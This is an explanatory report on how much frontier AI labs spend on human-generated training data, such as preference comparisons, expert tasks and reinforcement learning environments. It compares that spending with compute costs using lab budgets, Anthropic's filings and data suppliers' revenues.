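# How much frontier AI labs spend on human data, and its share of training costs

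## What human data is and how its share of training cost is calculated

In the AI industry, human data is training material that people are paid to make or judge for AI developers. For example, a worker might read two chatbot answers and mark the better one, or a tax accountant might write a worked solution to a problem, along with the criteria a program will use to grade a model's attempt at it. The leading American developers, or frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), all use such work, but none appears to publish its full cost. Outside estimates range from a few percent of the cost of training to several times the computing bill, mostly because estimators divide spending on human data by different costs.

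### Where paid work enters training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of books, code and web pages. This stage uses a lot of computing and very little commissioned writing. The resulting model has absorbed many facts but is poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant breeding. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences. This further training is called post-training, and nearly all human data goes into it.

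Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written examples that the lab buys. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response. This teaches the model to format answers and follow instructions. It works less well for tone or tact, where people find it hard to write the one correct response but easy to say which of two they prefer.

In preference tuning, the lab samples several answers from the fine-tuned model and pays people to compare them, which produces preference data. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick, and adjusts the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the main model from drifting too far from its starting point. Some developers skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the preference data. The expense recurs because,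 according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems keep updating their preference data and reward models.

The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts had in common. The lab needs tasks, graders and often a simulated workspace for the model to act in, which together make up a reinforcement learning environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, describe a copy of Excel in which the model must build a pivot table from raw sales data. The grader compares the result with a reference solution.

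Tasks of this kind become less useful as models improve. If every attempt at a task fails, or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing, because training relies on comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. So a lab whose models are improving has to keep buying harder tasks, even if it adds no new subjects.

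### From comparisons to expert tasks

Much of the early human data for chatbots consisted of quick comparisons by crowdworkers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of each comparison at about $1.30, or one to two cents if a language model writes the conversation and picks the better response. They trained three small open models on each kind of data with matched budgets. At every budget where they tried both, from $100 to $1,000, the AI-generated data did as well or better. Human comparisons became competitive on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and never did on summarization. The models were much smaller than frontier models and another language model judged the results, so I would not assume the findings apply to frontier labs. They do help explain why routine comparisons were the first kind of human data that labs could replace.

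Expert data is harder to replace. According to Palazzolo's *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, the contractors whom the supplier Mercor finds for OpenAI and others are often specialists in software engineering, law or medicine, who rate a model's answers or teach it a better approach. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that contractors also design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify what earns a reward and sometimes grade the model's work themselves. People still write most of the grading criteria, though some startups are trying to get models to do it.

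In response to demand, Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data, now sell environments as well. Riley (2026) reported in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor bought Deeptune, an environment builder, in July 2026. Buyers also now pay far more per unit. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, roughly 150 to 1,500 times the price of a crowdworker's comparison.

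Developers still use preference data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that they often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, but Lambert still treats it as a core stage for any model where performance matters. Expert tasks and environments seem to add to labs' earlier data purchases more than they replace them.

### What counts as human data

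The definition excludes some large data costs. When a lab licenses a newspaper's archive or settles with authors over copied books, it pays for text that already existed. People who say that data "costs more" than computing sometimes mean something other than what labs spend on human data. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, a position paper, estimated that paying people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. No lab pays this amount, which is an estimate of the value of labor that developers mostly got for free.

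Human data spending also excludes researchers' salaries, since researchers design the training and mostly do not produce the data. In an older breakdown of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and the remaining 2–6% to energy, with no separate line for human data.

AI-generated data belongs under compute costs, because the lab pays for computing when a model writes or judges the material. If a lab replaced a million crowdworker comparisons with AI-generated ones, at the prices Banerjee and colleagues give, its human-data spending would fall by $1.3 million and its compute spending would rise by less than $20,000. Human data would then make up a smaller share of the lab's costs, even though the lab would have as many comparisons as before.

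In-house annotators count toward spending on human data, but outsiders can rarely see them. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to rely less on suppliers, and that xAI has advertised for "AI tutors" since the company launched. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that labs in general had recently been doing substantially more of this work themselves. Estimates that add up suppliers' revenues miss these wages. They also fall whenever a lab moves a project in-house, even if the same people keep doing the same work.

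Environments are hard to classify because they combine human expertise and software. Typically, software engineers build the workspace, and doctors, lawyers or bankers write the tasks. Both groups' labor counts as human data because they are paid to make training material. Hosting, software licenses and automated production do not count. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that filtered about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub down to 21,336 usable programming tasks and used a language model to write the installation instructions. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. A lab could run a large reinforcement learning program in coding this way with rather little human data. Suppliers also often sell environments and tasks together, so it is not possible to tell from the price of a package how much of it paid for human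 work.

### The data share

Write D for what a lab spends on human data and C for what it spends on computing. Some authors report the ratio D/C. Others report the data share, which is human data as a fraction of the two costs together:

$$\text{data share} = \frac{D}{D + C} = \frac{D/C}{1 + D/C}$$

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, gives the best-known published ratio of human data cost to compute cost, 3.1. This corresponds to a share of 3.1/4.1, or 76%. The ratio and the share are nearly equal when human data is a small cost (a ratio of 0.05 is a share of 4.8%), but they diverge as the ratio grows. Doubling the ratio from 3.1 to 6.2 raises the share only from 76% to 86%. Neither measure gives human data's fraction of a model's whole cost, because both leave out staff and the lab's other expenses.

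Whether the share is rising depends on growth rates. If D grows by a fraction g in a year and C grows by a fraction h, then

$$\left(\frac{D}{C}\right)_{\text{next year}} = \frac{D}{C} \times \frac{1+g}{1+h}$$

so the share rises only if D grows faster than C in percentage terms. A boom in human data is not enough. Take a lab that doubles its human-data spending from $100 million to $200 million while its compute spending triples from $900 million to $2.7 billion. The share falls from 10% to about 7%.

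### Three choices of compute cost

The formula leaves open what to put in for C, and three different quantities are in common use.

Final-run compute is the cost of the one training run that produced a released model, including its post-training. Labs rarely disclose it, so outsiders work it out from the estimated number of arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

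$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{chip's peak operations per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on the chips Denain and Wu assume, with 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, the computing cost is about $45 million. They allow pretraining utilization to range from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3. The cost is $24 million with 35% utilization at $1.50 and $112 million with 15% utilization at $3, so even this narrowest measure of C is uncertain by a factor of more than four.

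Research compute is much larger than the compute for the final run because it also includes experiments, failed runs, models that were never released and synthetic data generation. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The same human-data budget is therefore roughly four to ten times as large relative to spending on the final run as it is relative to spending on research compute.

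The widest measure counts all compute, including the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving. For a company with that split, using this measure roughly halves the ratio again.

An invented lab with about those proportions, spending $600 million a year on human data, would look like this:

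| Measure of compute | C | Ratio D/C | Data share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | $400 million | 1.5 | 60% |
| Research compute | $4 billion | 0.15 | 13% |
| All compute, including serving customers | $8 billion | 0.075 | 7% |

Someone could accurately say that this lab spends more on human data than on training its models, or that its spending on human data is tiny compared with its computing budget.

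Final-run compute is the right measure for estimating the cost of repeating a run whose recipe is already known, but then D should include only the data used in that run. All compute suits questions about the company's finances as a whole. For a lab's yearly spending on human data, I think research compute is the best comparison, since both cover a year of experiments and failed attempts as well as the models that came out. Zhu and Kang chose final-run compute, and state that they exclude earlier research and the capital cost of building data centers.

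### A year's budget and the cost of one model

Zhu and Kang's ratio also mixes an annual figure with per-model costs. It compares a year of data suppliers' revenues with the cost of the final training runs of a handful of well-known models. A year's budget pays for data used in several models, in abandoned models and in models released the following year, while the cost of one model includes things the lab bought long before.

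Reuse makes it hard to work out how much of a lab's spending belongs to each model. Kourabi and Patel say that labs buy replicas of websites once and keep them for future models, and that they use records of old training runs in later training. If a lab pays $300 million for environments and trains three models in them, an accountant could assign the whole sum to the first model or $100 million to each. Compute spending is also hard to divide, because Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so these releases share one pretraining cost. Denain and Wu count a shared base model once. They also match each period's spending to the models released one quarter later, since a lab pays for most of the work before the release.

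The two kinds of cost can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's research compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI's human-data spending had stayed flat, it would probably have risen as a share of the flagship model's final-run cost and would certainly have fallen as a share of the year's research compute spending.

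## What the labs' budgets and filings show

Yearly figures for human data are public for only two of the five labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is a plan and Anthropic's is an amount the company had discussed, so neither shows actual spending. For Google, Meta and xAI, reports of a supplier contract, a share purchase and the size of an annotation team give partial estimates at best.

### OpenAI

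In September 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported on how OpenAI and Anthropic were teaching models to use office software. According to ForkLog's summary of that reporting, *Office AI*, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on human experts and reinforcement learning environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. Because the year was already two-thirds over, the 2025 figure may be close to what OpenAI spent, unless it came from an older budget.

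Experts and environments probably account for most of what OpenAI buys. But the total may leave out routine comparisons and the wages of OpenAI's own human data team. It may also include software and hosting for the environments, which are not human data.

If OpenAI's spending on human data grew steadily from $1 billion to $8 billion over five years, it would rise about 52% a year, reaching $1.5 billion in 2026 and $2.3 billion in 2027. No revised forecast for human data seems to have come out since, but OpenAI's wider finances have changed a lot. Late in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's cash burn for the year about 80% above an earlier projection. The $1.5 billion estimate for 2026 is too low if spending on human data grew along with everything else, but it could still be about right if the extra money went mostly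 to computing.

Some of the planned increase may reflect higher pay. ForkLog reports that at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to OpenAI, about 20% of contractors earned more than $90 an hour, and that rates for top experts were likely to reach $150–250 within 18 months. At $90 an hour, $1 billion buys about 11 million hours of work, or 5,500 people working full time for a year. At $200 an hour, $8 billion buys 40 million hours, so eight times the money would buy only 3.6 times the work. These numbers are rough because most of Labelbox's contractors earned less than $90 and part of any budget goes to software and suppliers' margins. Suppliers like Labelbox also benefit when buyers expect higher prices.

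OpenAI's accounts are consistent with the $1 billion plan but do not confirm it. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites audited 2025 statements that show $19.18 billion of research and development expense, including $10.59 billion that went to Microsoft. That leaves about $8.6 billion for research staff, other computing suppliers, human data and anything else OpenAI books as research. A $1 billion data budget would be about 12% of that remainder.

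### Anthropic

The best-known figure for Anthropic comes from the same reporting. Barber and Denain relay that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year to about September 2026, but ForkLog describes a rumor that it might allocate *up to* $1 billion to build and operate virtual applications. Both accounts describe a budget Anthropic was considering, and there is no public evidence that it adopted one of that size.

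The figure also differs from OpenAI's in covering only environments, so it would leave out experts who rate answers or write solutions outside an environment. If it includes the cost of operating the environments, some of it is computing spending. The two $1 billion figures don't show that the labs spend about the same on human data, since they cover different categories and one is a plan while the other is a discussion.

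Barber and Denain's interviewees said that contracts for environments often run to six or seven figures a quarter. At $2.5 million a quarter, Anthropic would need about 100 contracts to spend $1 billion in a year. Simulated workspaces alone would not add up to $1 billion. Simple website replicas cost around $20,000 each, and one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack at about $300,000. Even a thousand workspaces at the higher price would cost $300 million.

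Most of the budget would therefore have to go to tasks, or to exclusive rights, which two founders said make a deal four to five times as expensive. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, that training takes about $2,400 in compute per task. On that estimate, training on 500,000 tasks bought at $2,000 each would need $1.2 billion of compute, and training on 5 million bought at $200 each would need $12 billion. Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2026, including the cost of serving customers, was $18.8 billion. A $1 billion budget is easier to believe if Anthropic was mostly buying expensive tasks or exclusivity, though a lab might also buy tasks it never uses.

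Anthropic's accounts set a firmer limit on how much it could have recorded as human data expense. The company had to register with US regulators before selling shares to the public in November 2026, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, made its finances public. Two reports on the filings, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*, list compute and infrastructure as a separate expense but give no figure for human data or contractors.

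An operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue, so adding the loss to revenue gives total operating costs. Subtracting compute leaves everything else. For the first half of 2026, in billions of dollars:

$$16.286 + 0.693 - 8.945 = 8.034$$

Anthropic therefore spent at most about $8.0 billion on human data in those six months. This upper limit is very loose, because the $8.0 billion also covered salaries, marketing, legal work, offices and possibly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude.

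Excluding Anthropic's non-cash costs somewhat lowers the upper limit on its human data spending. Parekh (2026) reports adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the same half in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing. According to Sacra, the adjusted results exclude stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Data suppliers generally want cash, so neither item is likely to include much human data. Subtracting the $1.6 billion and the compute expense from revenue leaves about $5.7 billion in other costs.

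The same calculation works for two other periods. The figures for the third quarter come from an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 2. All amounts are in billions of dollars:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Compute and infrastructure | Ceiling on human data | Ceiling without non-cash items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 1.163 | 2.1 | 2.334 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.286 | 0.693 | 8.945 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
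| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.956 | 0.567 | 9.863 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

The gap between the two ceilings is especially wide in the third quarter because Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Anthropic also went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this change to computing capacity that Anthropic rented on short contracts, so the loss is not evidence of a jump in data spending.

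In all three periods, Anthropic spent more on compute than on everything else combined, so it spent more on compute than on human data. But the compute figure includes the cost of serving customers, so it does not show how spending on human data compares with spending on research compute.

The table shows that Anthropic's cash costs other than compute, including all salaries, were about $0.7 billion in the first half of 2025, or $1.4 billion at a yearly rate. The spending under discussion, more than $1 billion a year on environments, would have been an enormous step for a company of that size. By the first half of 2026 Anthropic could have afforded it easily, since $500 million per half-year is about 9% of the $5.7 billion it spent on costs other than compute. The accounts are consistent with Anthropic having spent the full amount, much less, or several times more. The eightfold rise in the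 tighter ceiling does not show that spending on human data grew eightfold, since hiring and marketing could explain most of the rise.

Actual spending could also exceed these ceilings in two ways. Anthropic may record the cost of some environments under infrastructure, which the calculation excludes. It may also treat purchased environments as assets and spread their cost over several years, in which case it could pay more in a given period than it reports as an expense. Neither seems likely to matter much, because the ceiling is so loose.

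### Google

The main public figure for Google covers one supplier, Scale AI, a large data-labeling company. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, after paying it about $150 million in 2024. Google probably did not pay the full $200 million. Reuters' sources said Google planned to cut ties with Scale because Meta was buying nearly half of the company, and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over the work. Data suppliers learn a lot about what a lab is trying to improve, so labs have good reason to avoid a supplier partly owned by a rival.

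Nobody seems to have published the value of the contracts that replaced Scale's. According to The Information, Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has also used raters employed by the outsourcing company GlobalLogic to judge its models' answers.

The $200 million is best read as a lower bound on what Google planned to spend across all its suppliers in 2025. The total could be several times higher, and no yearly figure appears to be public.

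### Meta

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, at a price that valued the company at about $29 billion. Meta comes up in discussions of data spending mostly because of this deal, but the money bought shares that Meta could later sell and did not pay for annotation. Scale said at the time that the proceeds would go to its shareholders and to employees with vested equity. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, also left to work on AI at Meta, so part of the price was arguably for hiring him.

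Meta's $14.3 billion share purchase is also too large to treat as a data budget. Scale's revenue from all its customers in 2024 was about $870 million, according to Reuters, so the payment would have covered about 16 years of sales at that rate. It is better compared with the $1 billion that Scale's competitor Surge was seeking from investors, which ForkLog mentions in the same sentence. An estimate that counted the share purchase as human data would put Meta's spending at more than ten times OpenAI's planned budget for the same year.

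Meta also buys data work from Scale, which said the deal would substantially expand the business between them. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers in Meta's new AI lab were also working with Surge and Mercor. No yearly total for these purchases appears to be public.

### xAI

xAI has relied heavily on its in-house AI tutors. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that the company had laid off about 500 of them, roughly a third of a team of about 1,500. xAI's job advertisements have offered tutors $35 to $65 an hour. If all 1,500 worked 2,000 hours a year at those rates, their wages would come to between $105 million and $195 million. For the 1,000 who remained, the range would be $70 million to $130 million.

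The cuts may not have reduced spending for long. xAI announced at about the same time that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, and specialists usually cost more per hour than generalists. The estimate also leaves out managers, payroll taxes and any outside suppliers. Barber and Denain note that job postings show xAI also builds environments in-house. They list several reasons for labs to do this, including avoiding suppliers' margins and keeping training priorities confidential.

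There appears to be no public figure for xAI's yearly spending on human data. SpaceX, which listed its shares in June 2026, now owns xAI, so xAI's annotation costs are part of the accounts of a company that also builds rockets and satellites.

### The five labs side by side

The amounts below cover different periods and different kinds of spending, so adding them up would not give an industry total.

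| Lab | Amount | Period | What it covers | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $1 billion | 2025 | Human experts and environments | Planned | The Information, via ForkLog |
| OpenAI | $8 billion | 2030 | Human experts and environments | Forecast | The Information, via ForkLog |
| Anthropic | More than $1 billion | Year from September 2025 | Environments only | Discussed | The Information, via Barber and Denain |
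| Anthropic | At most $8.0 billion, or $5.7 billion without non-cash items | First half of 2026 | All operating costs except compute | Ceiling calculated from accounts | EconoTimes and Parekh |
| Google | About $200 million | 2025 | Payments to Scale | Planned, probably not paid in full | Reuters |
| Meta | No yearly total | – | The $14.3 billion for Scale bought shares | – | – |
| xAI | $105–195 million | Yearly rate before the September 2025 layoffs | Wages of in-house annotators | Calculated from team size and advertised pay | Business Insider and xAI's job advertisements |

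## What the revenues of data suppliers show

Data suppliers' revenue is money their customers spent, so it gives a second way to estimate what labs spend on human data. The right figure is gross revenue, which is everything customers pay. Net revenue leaves out what the supplier pays its contractors, which is most of the money. Many published figures are run rates, which scale up a recent month or quarter to a full year. Some suppliers have grown more than tenfold in a year, and for them a run rate can be several times what customers paid over the year.

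### Mercor

Mercor is the best-documented supplier because The Information obtained its financial documents. Mercor had $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. Its 2025 revenue was therefore about

$$\frac{\$614\text{ million}}{1.70} \approx \$361\text{ million}$$

Much larger figures were reported at the time. AllMind AI, a financial news site, put Mercor's run rate near $450 million in autumn 2025, up from $75 million in February. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that the run rate reached $760 million by the end of the year. These figures are compatible with $361 million, since smooth growth between the run rates would give roughly $300 million for the year. But treating the December run rate as a year of customer spending would overstate that spending by a factor of two.

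The same caution applies to 2026. Mercor's run rate reportedly reached $2 billion in June, and Sacra estimates that it will be $3 billion at the end of October. Revenue in the first half averaged about $100 million a month, or $1.2 billion a year. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese-language profile of the company, reports that Mercor disclosed in May that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. Contractors get about two-thirds of revenue, so those payments imply a run rate of about $1.1 billion. At a $2 billion run rate, Mercor would pay contractors nearly $26 million a week. Either the May disclosure was already out of date or June was an unusually good month.

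About 91% of the first-half revenue, or $559 million, came from makers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses). The five frontier labs paid less than this, because the category also includes newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta may have contributed little after March, when hackers stole data from Mercor and Meta suspended its work with the company. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in July that every frontier lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). His claim seems inconsistent with a report that Meta had still not resumed work later that month, in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting.

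Mercor expects to depend less on the labs. When it raised $750 million in November 2026, it said the money would help it sell evaluation and training to ordinary companies, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) lists big technology companies, developers of open models and Fortune 500 firms among those adopting Mercor's services, but gives no revenue for them. Mercor's forecast for investors, which 周 also describes, has gross revenue of almost $69 billion in 2030, with less than a third from foundation-model companies. A third would be $23 billion, nearly three times what OpenAI was planning to spend on experts and environments that year. The forecast is weak evidence about what labs will spend, because it comes from a company raising money.

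### The other suppliers

Surge AI was probably the largest supplier in 2024. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) cites Forbes for revenue of $1.2 billion that year, and SiliconANGLE (2025) relays a Reuters report of more than $1 billion. The only public figure for 2025 seems to be $1.4 billion, from *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026), which gives no source for it.

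Before the Meta deal, Scale AI reportedly expected its revenue to rise from about $870 million in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025. Its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). Scale AI (2026) also described "over $1B in new business", which presumably means contracts signed rather than revenue, and Heath (2026), in *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal*, gives a billion-dollar run rate, which is an annualized figure rather than revenue for the year.

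A growing part of Scale's revenue comes from customers other than frontier labs. The company builds AI applications for businesses and governments, and says revenue from these more than doubled in the second half of 2025. It also won two US defense contracts that year, worth nearly $200 million in total. Scale says its data business grew strongly as well, but doesn't publish how its revenue divides between data and applications.

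Handshake, which began as a job site for students, shows how far a run rate can exceed the previous year's revenue. The Information reports that its gross run rate from AI training was $5–10 million in spring 2025, $550 million in January 2026 and nearly $1 billion in April 2026. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* estimates that it was $80 million in August 2025. If the run rate grew smoothly between these points, Handshake's AI revenue for all of 2025 was only about $100 million, less than a fifth of the January run rate.

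Sources also give two figures for Handshake's net revenue. Augment's *Handshake*, a page on a site for trading private shares, gives about $300 million after contractor pay, while Asplund's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* gives about $450 million. The difference matches the roughly $150 million that Handshake earns from its older recruiting business, which does not supply human data.

Turing's chief executive said in a company announcement that its annual recurring revenue had reached $300 million in 2024, up from $100 million a year earlier. The $300 million is often reported as revenue for 2024, for example in Reuters' *AI data startup Turing triples revenue to $300 million* (2025). If the growth was smooth, customers paid about $180 million during that year. No later figure seems to be public.

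Two younger companies have grown quickly. Sacra's *micro1* estimates that micro1, which recruits experts for AI labs, grew from a run rate of $125 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in October 2026. Fleet, a startup that sells environments, grew from a run rate of $1 million late one year to more than $60 million the next, according to The Information. Fleet calculates its run rate by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so customers paid it a little over $15 million that quarter.

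| Supplier | Amount | Period | Gross or net | Actual or run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $361 million | 2025 | Gross | Actual, derived | The Information |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Gross | Actual | The Information |
| Mercor | $3 billion | October 2026 | Gross | Run rate, estimated | Sacra |
| Surge | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Probably gross | Actual | Nguyen |
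| Surge | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Probably gross | Actual, weakly sourced | Moreau |
| Scale | $870 million | 2024 | Probably gross | Actual | Forbes |
| Scale | Just under $1 billion | 2025 | Probably gross | Actual | Forbes |
| Handshake (AI only) | Nearly $1 billion | April 2026 | Gross | Run rate | The Information |
| Turing | $300 million | End of 2024 | Not stated | Run rate | Turing |
| micro1 | $1 billion | October 2026 | Not stated | Run rate, estimated | Sacra |
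| Fleet | More than $60 million | Latest reported quarter | Not stated | Run rate | The Information |

### A range for the whole market

The table below adds up the larger suppliers' yearly revenues in billions of dollars, using converted run rates and guesses where figures are missing. The 2026 column is the least certain. Its upper figure for Mercor assumes that the run rate climbed to $3 billion by October and stays there. The lower figure assumes that June's run rate was a little inflated and that revenue stopped growing after that. The column also assumes that Handshake and micro1 stay near their latest run rates, and that Scale, Surge and Turing don't grow, because there are no 2026 figures for them.

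| Supplier | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 1.0–1.2 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.2–1.4 |
| Scale | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Turing | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mercor | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.5–2.0 |
| Handshake (AI only) | – | 0.1 | 0.8–0.9 |
| micro1 | – | 0.04 | 0.4–0.5 |
| **Total** | **2.1–2.4** | **3.0–3.2** | **5.2–6.1** |
| **Possible spending by the five frontier labs** | **1.2–3.0** | **1.8–4.0** | **3.1–7.6** |

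The range in the last row is much wider because the total could be wrong in either direction. The total overstates frontier labs' spending because it includes revenue from other customers, such as the Pentagon, Microsoft and smaller AI developers, and because it counts some money twice. Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for frontier labs through Scale, according to 周, and TBPN Digest (2025) reports that large annotation companies went to Handshake for people with doctorates. If a lab pays Scale $100 and Scale pays Mercor $80 of that, the two companies report $180 of revenue between them. The low end of the range therefore counts only 60% of the suppliers' total.

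The high end adds 25% because the table leaves out Invisible, Labelbox, GlobalLogic and dozens of small environment startups. Both percentages are guesses, since suppliers rarely say how much each customer pays. Neither end includes spending on in-house annotators, such as xAI's tutors.

Josh Bersin's *Handshake Acquires Uplimit* puts the market for data labeling and AI training at over $7 billion. This is somewhat more than the suppliers' total for 2026, as expected, since the figure covers many more buyers and sellers.

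OpenAI's plan to spend about $1 billion in 2025 fits these numbers. That is about a third of the six suppliers' revenue that year, a large share for one customer but plausible for the biggest buyer. The $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments alone is harder to reconcile with them. Supplying that much would take about 16 companies the size of Fleet, all selling only to Anthropic. Mercor, Surge and other large suppliers also sell environments, but Mercor's revenue from all foundation-model companies for all kinds of work was $559 million in six months. Anthropic probably either spent well under $1 billion on environments from outside suppliers or bought most of them from the large ones.

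### What the money buys

Pay varies widely with the kind of work. Mercor's experts have averaged more than $85 an hour, according to Sacra. 周 describes a Mercor advertisement offering $70–80 an hour to lawyers who have practiced in China. 周 also describes a project involving Meta's short videos that paid some workers $21 an hour before Mercor invited them to another at $16. TBPN Digest reports that Handshake's experts earn from $60 to more than $100 an hour, and Josh Bersin reports rates of up to $300 an hour for the rarest skills.

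The lab pays more than the worker receives. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs (mostly contractor pay), was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, an expert who earns $85 an hour costs the lab about $127, and $1 billion buys

$$\frac{\$1\text{ billion} \times 0.67}{\$85\text{ per hour}} \approx 7.9\text{ million hours}$$

This is the work of about 3,900 people for a year, at 2,000 hours each. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest pay rates:

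| Hourly pay | Cost to the lab per hour | Hours for $1 billion | Full-time workers for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 | $24 | 42 million | 21,000 |
| $85 | $127 | 7.9 million | 3,900 |
| $300 | $448 | 2.2 million | 1,100 |

The $85 average may be too high for Mercor's workforce as a whole. The company said in May that more than 30,000 contractors were active each week, so a weekly payroll of $14 million comes to about $470 each. At $85 an hour, that pays for five and a half hours of work, but the advertisement for lawyers asked for at least 20 hours a week. Either most contractors work very little or many earn far less than $85 an hour. If many earn far less, $1 billion buys more hours than calculated, but a smaller share of them comes from highly paid experts.

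Suppliers' margins also affect how much work a lab gets for its money. 茄子 reports that Mercor's gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and that the company expects 46% in 2027. If pay stayed at $85 an hour, $1 billion would buy 8.6 million hours of work in 2025 but 6.4 million in 2027, so a lab could increase its spending on human data by a third between those years and get no extra work.

Labs often pay by the task instead, usually $200 to $2,000. That covers about 1.6 to 16 hours of work by an expert paid $85 an hour, plus the supplier's margin. The higher prices make sense for the debugging tasks that 周 describes in a software benchmark by Mercor and the coding company Cognition. For one task, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs, hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, sets up chat records and monitoring tools, and prepares a reference fix. Barber and Denain heard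 of especially complex software tasks at $20,000, but these are rare. Labs often buy the workspace separately, for roughly $20,000 to $300,000.

Multiplying the price of a complex annotation by the total number of annotations can greatly overstate spending. Reuters quotes Turing as saying that one complex annotation can cost hundreds of dollars, and reports that Meta used more than 10 million human annotations to train Llama 3. At $200 each, 10 million annotations would have cost $2 billion, about as much as Scale and Surge together received from all their customers in 2024, so most of them must have cost far less. At $1.30 each, the price of a crowdworker's comparison, they would have cost $13 million.

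## Estimates of the data share and whether it is rising

Zhu and Kang provide the main published evidence that labs spend more on human data than on computing. They estimated that the combined 2024 revenues of major data suppliers, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, were 3.1 times the computing cost of the final training runs for six models released that year. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

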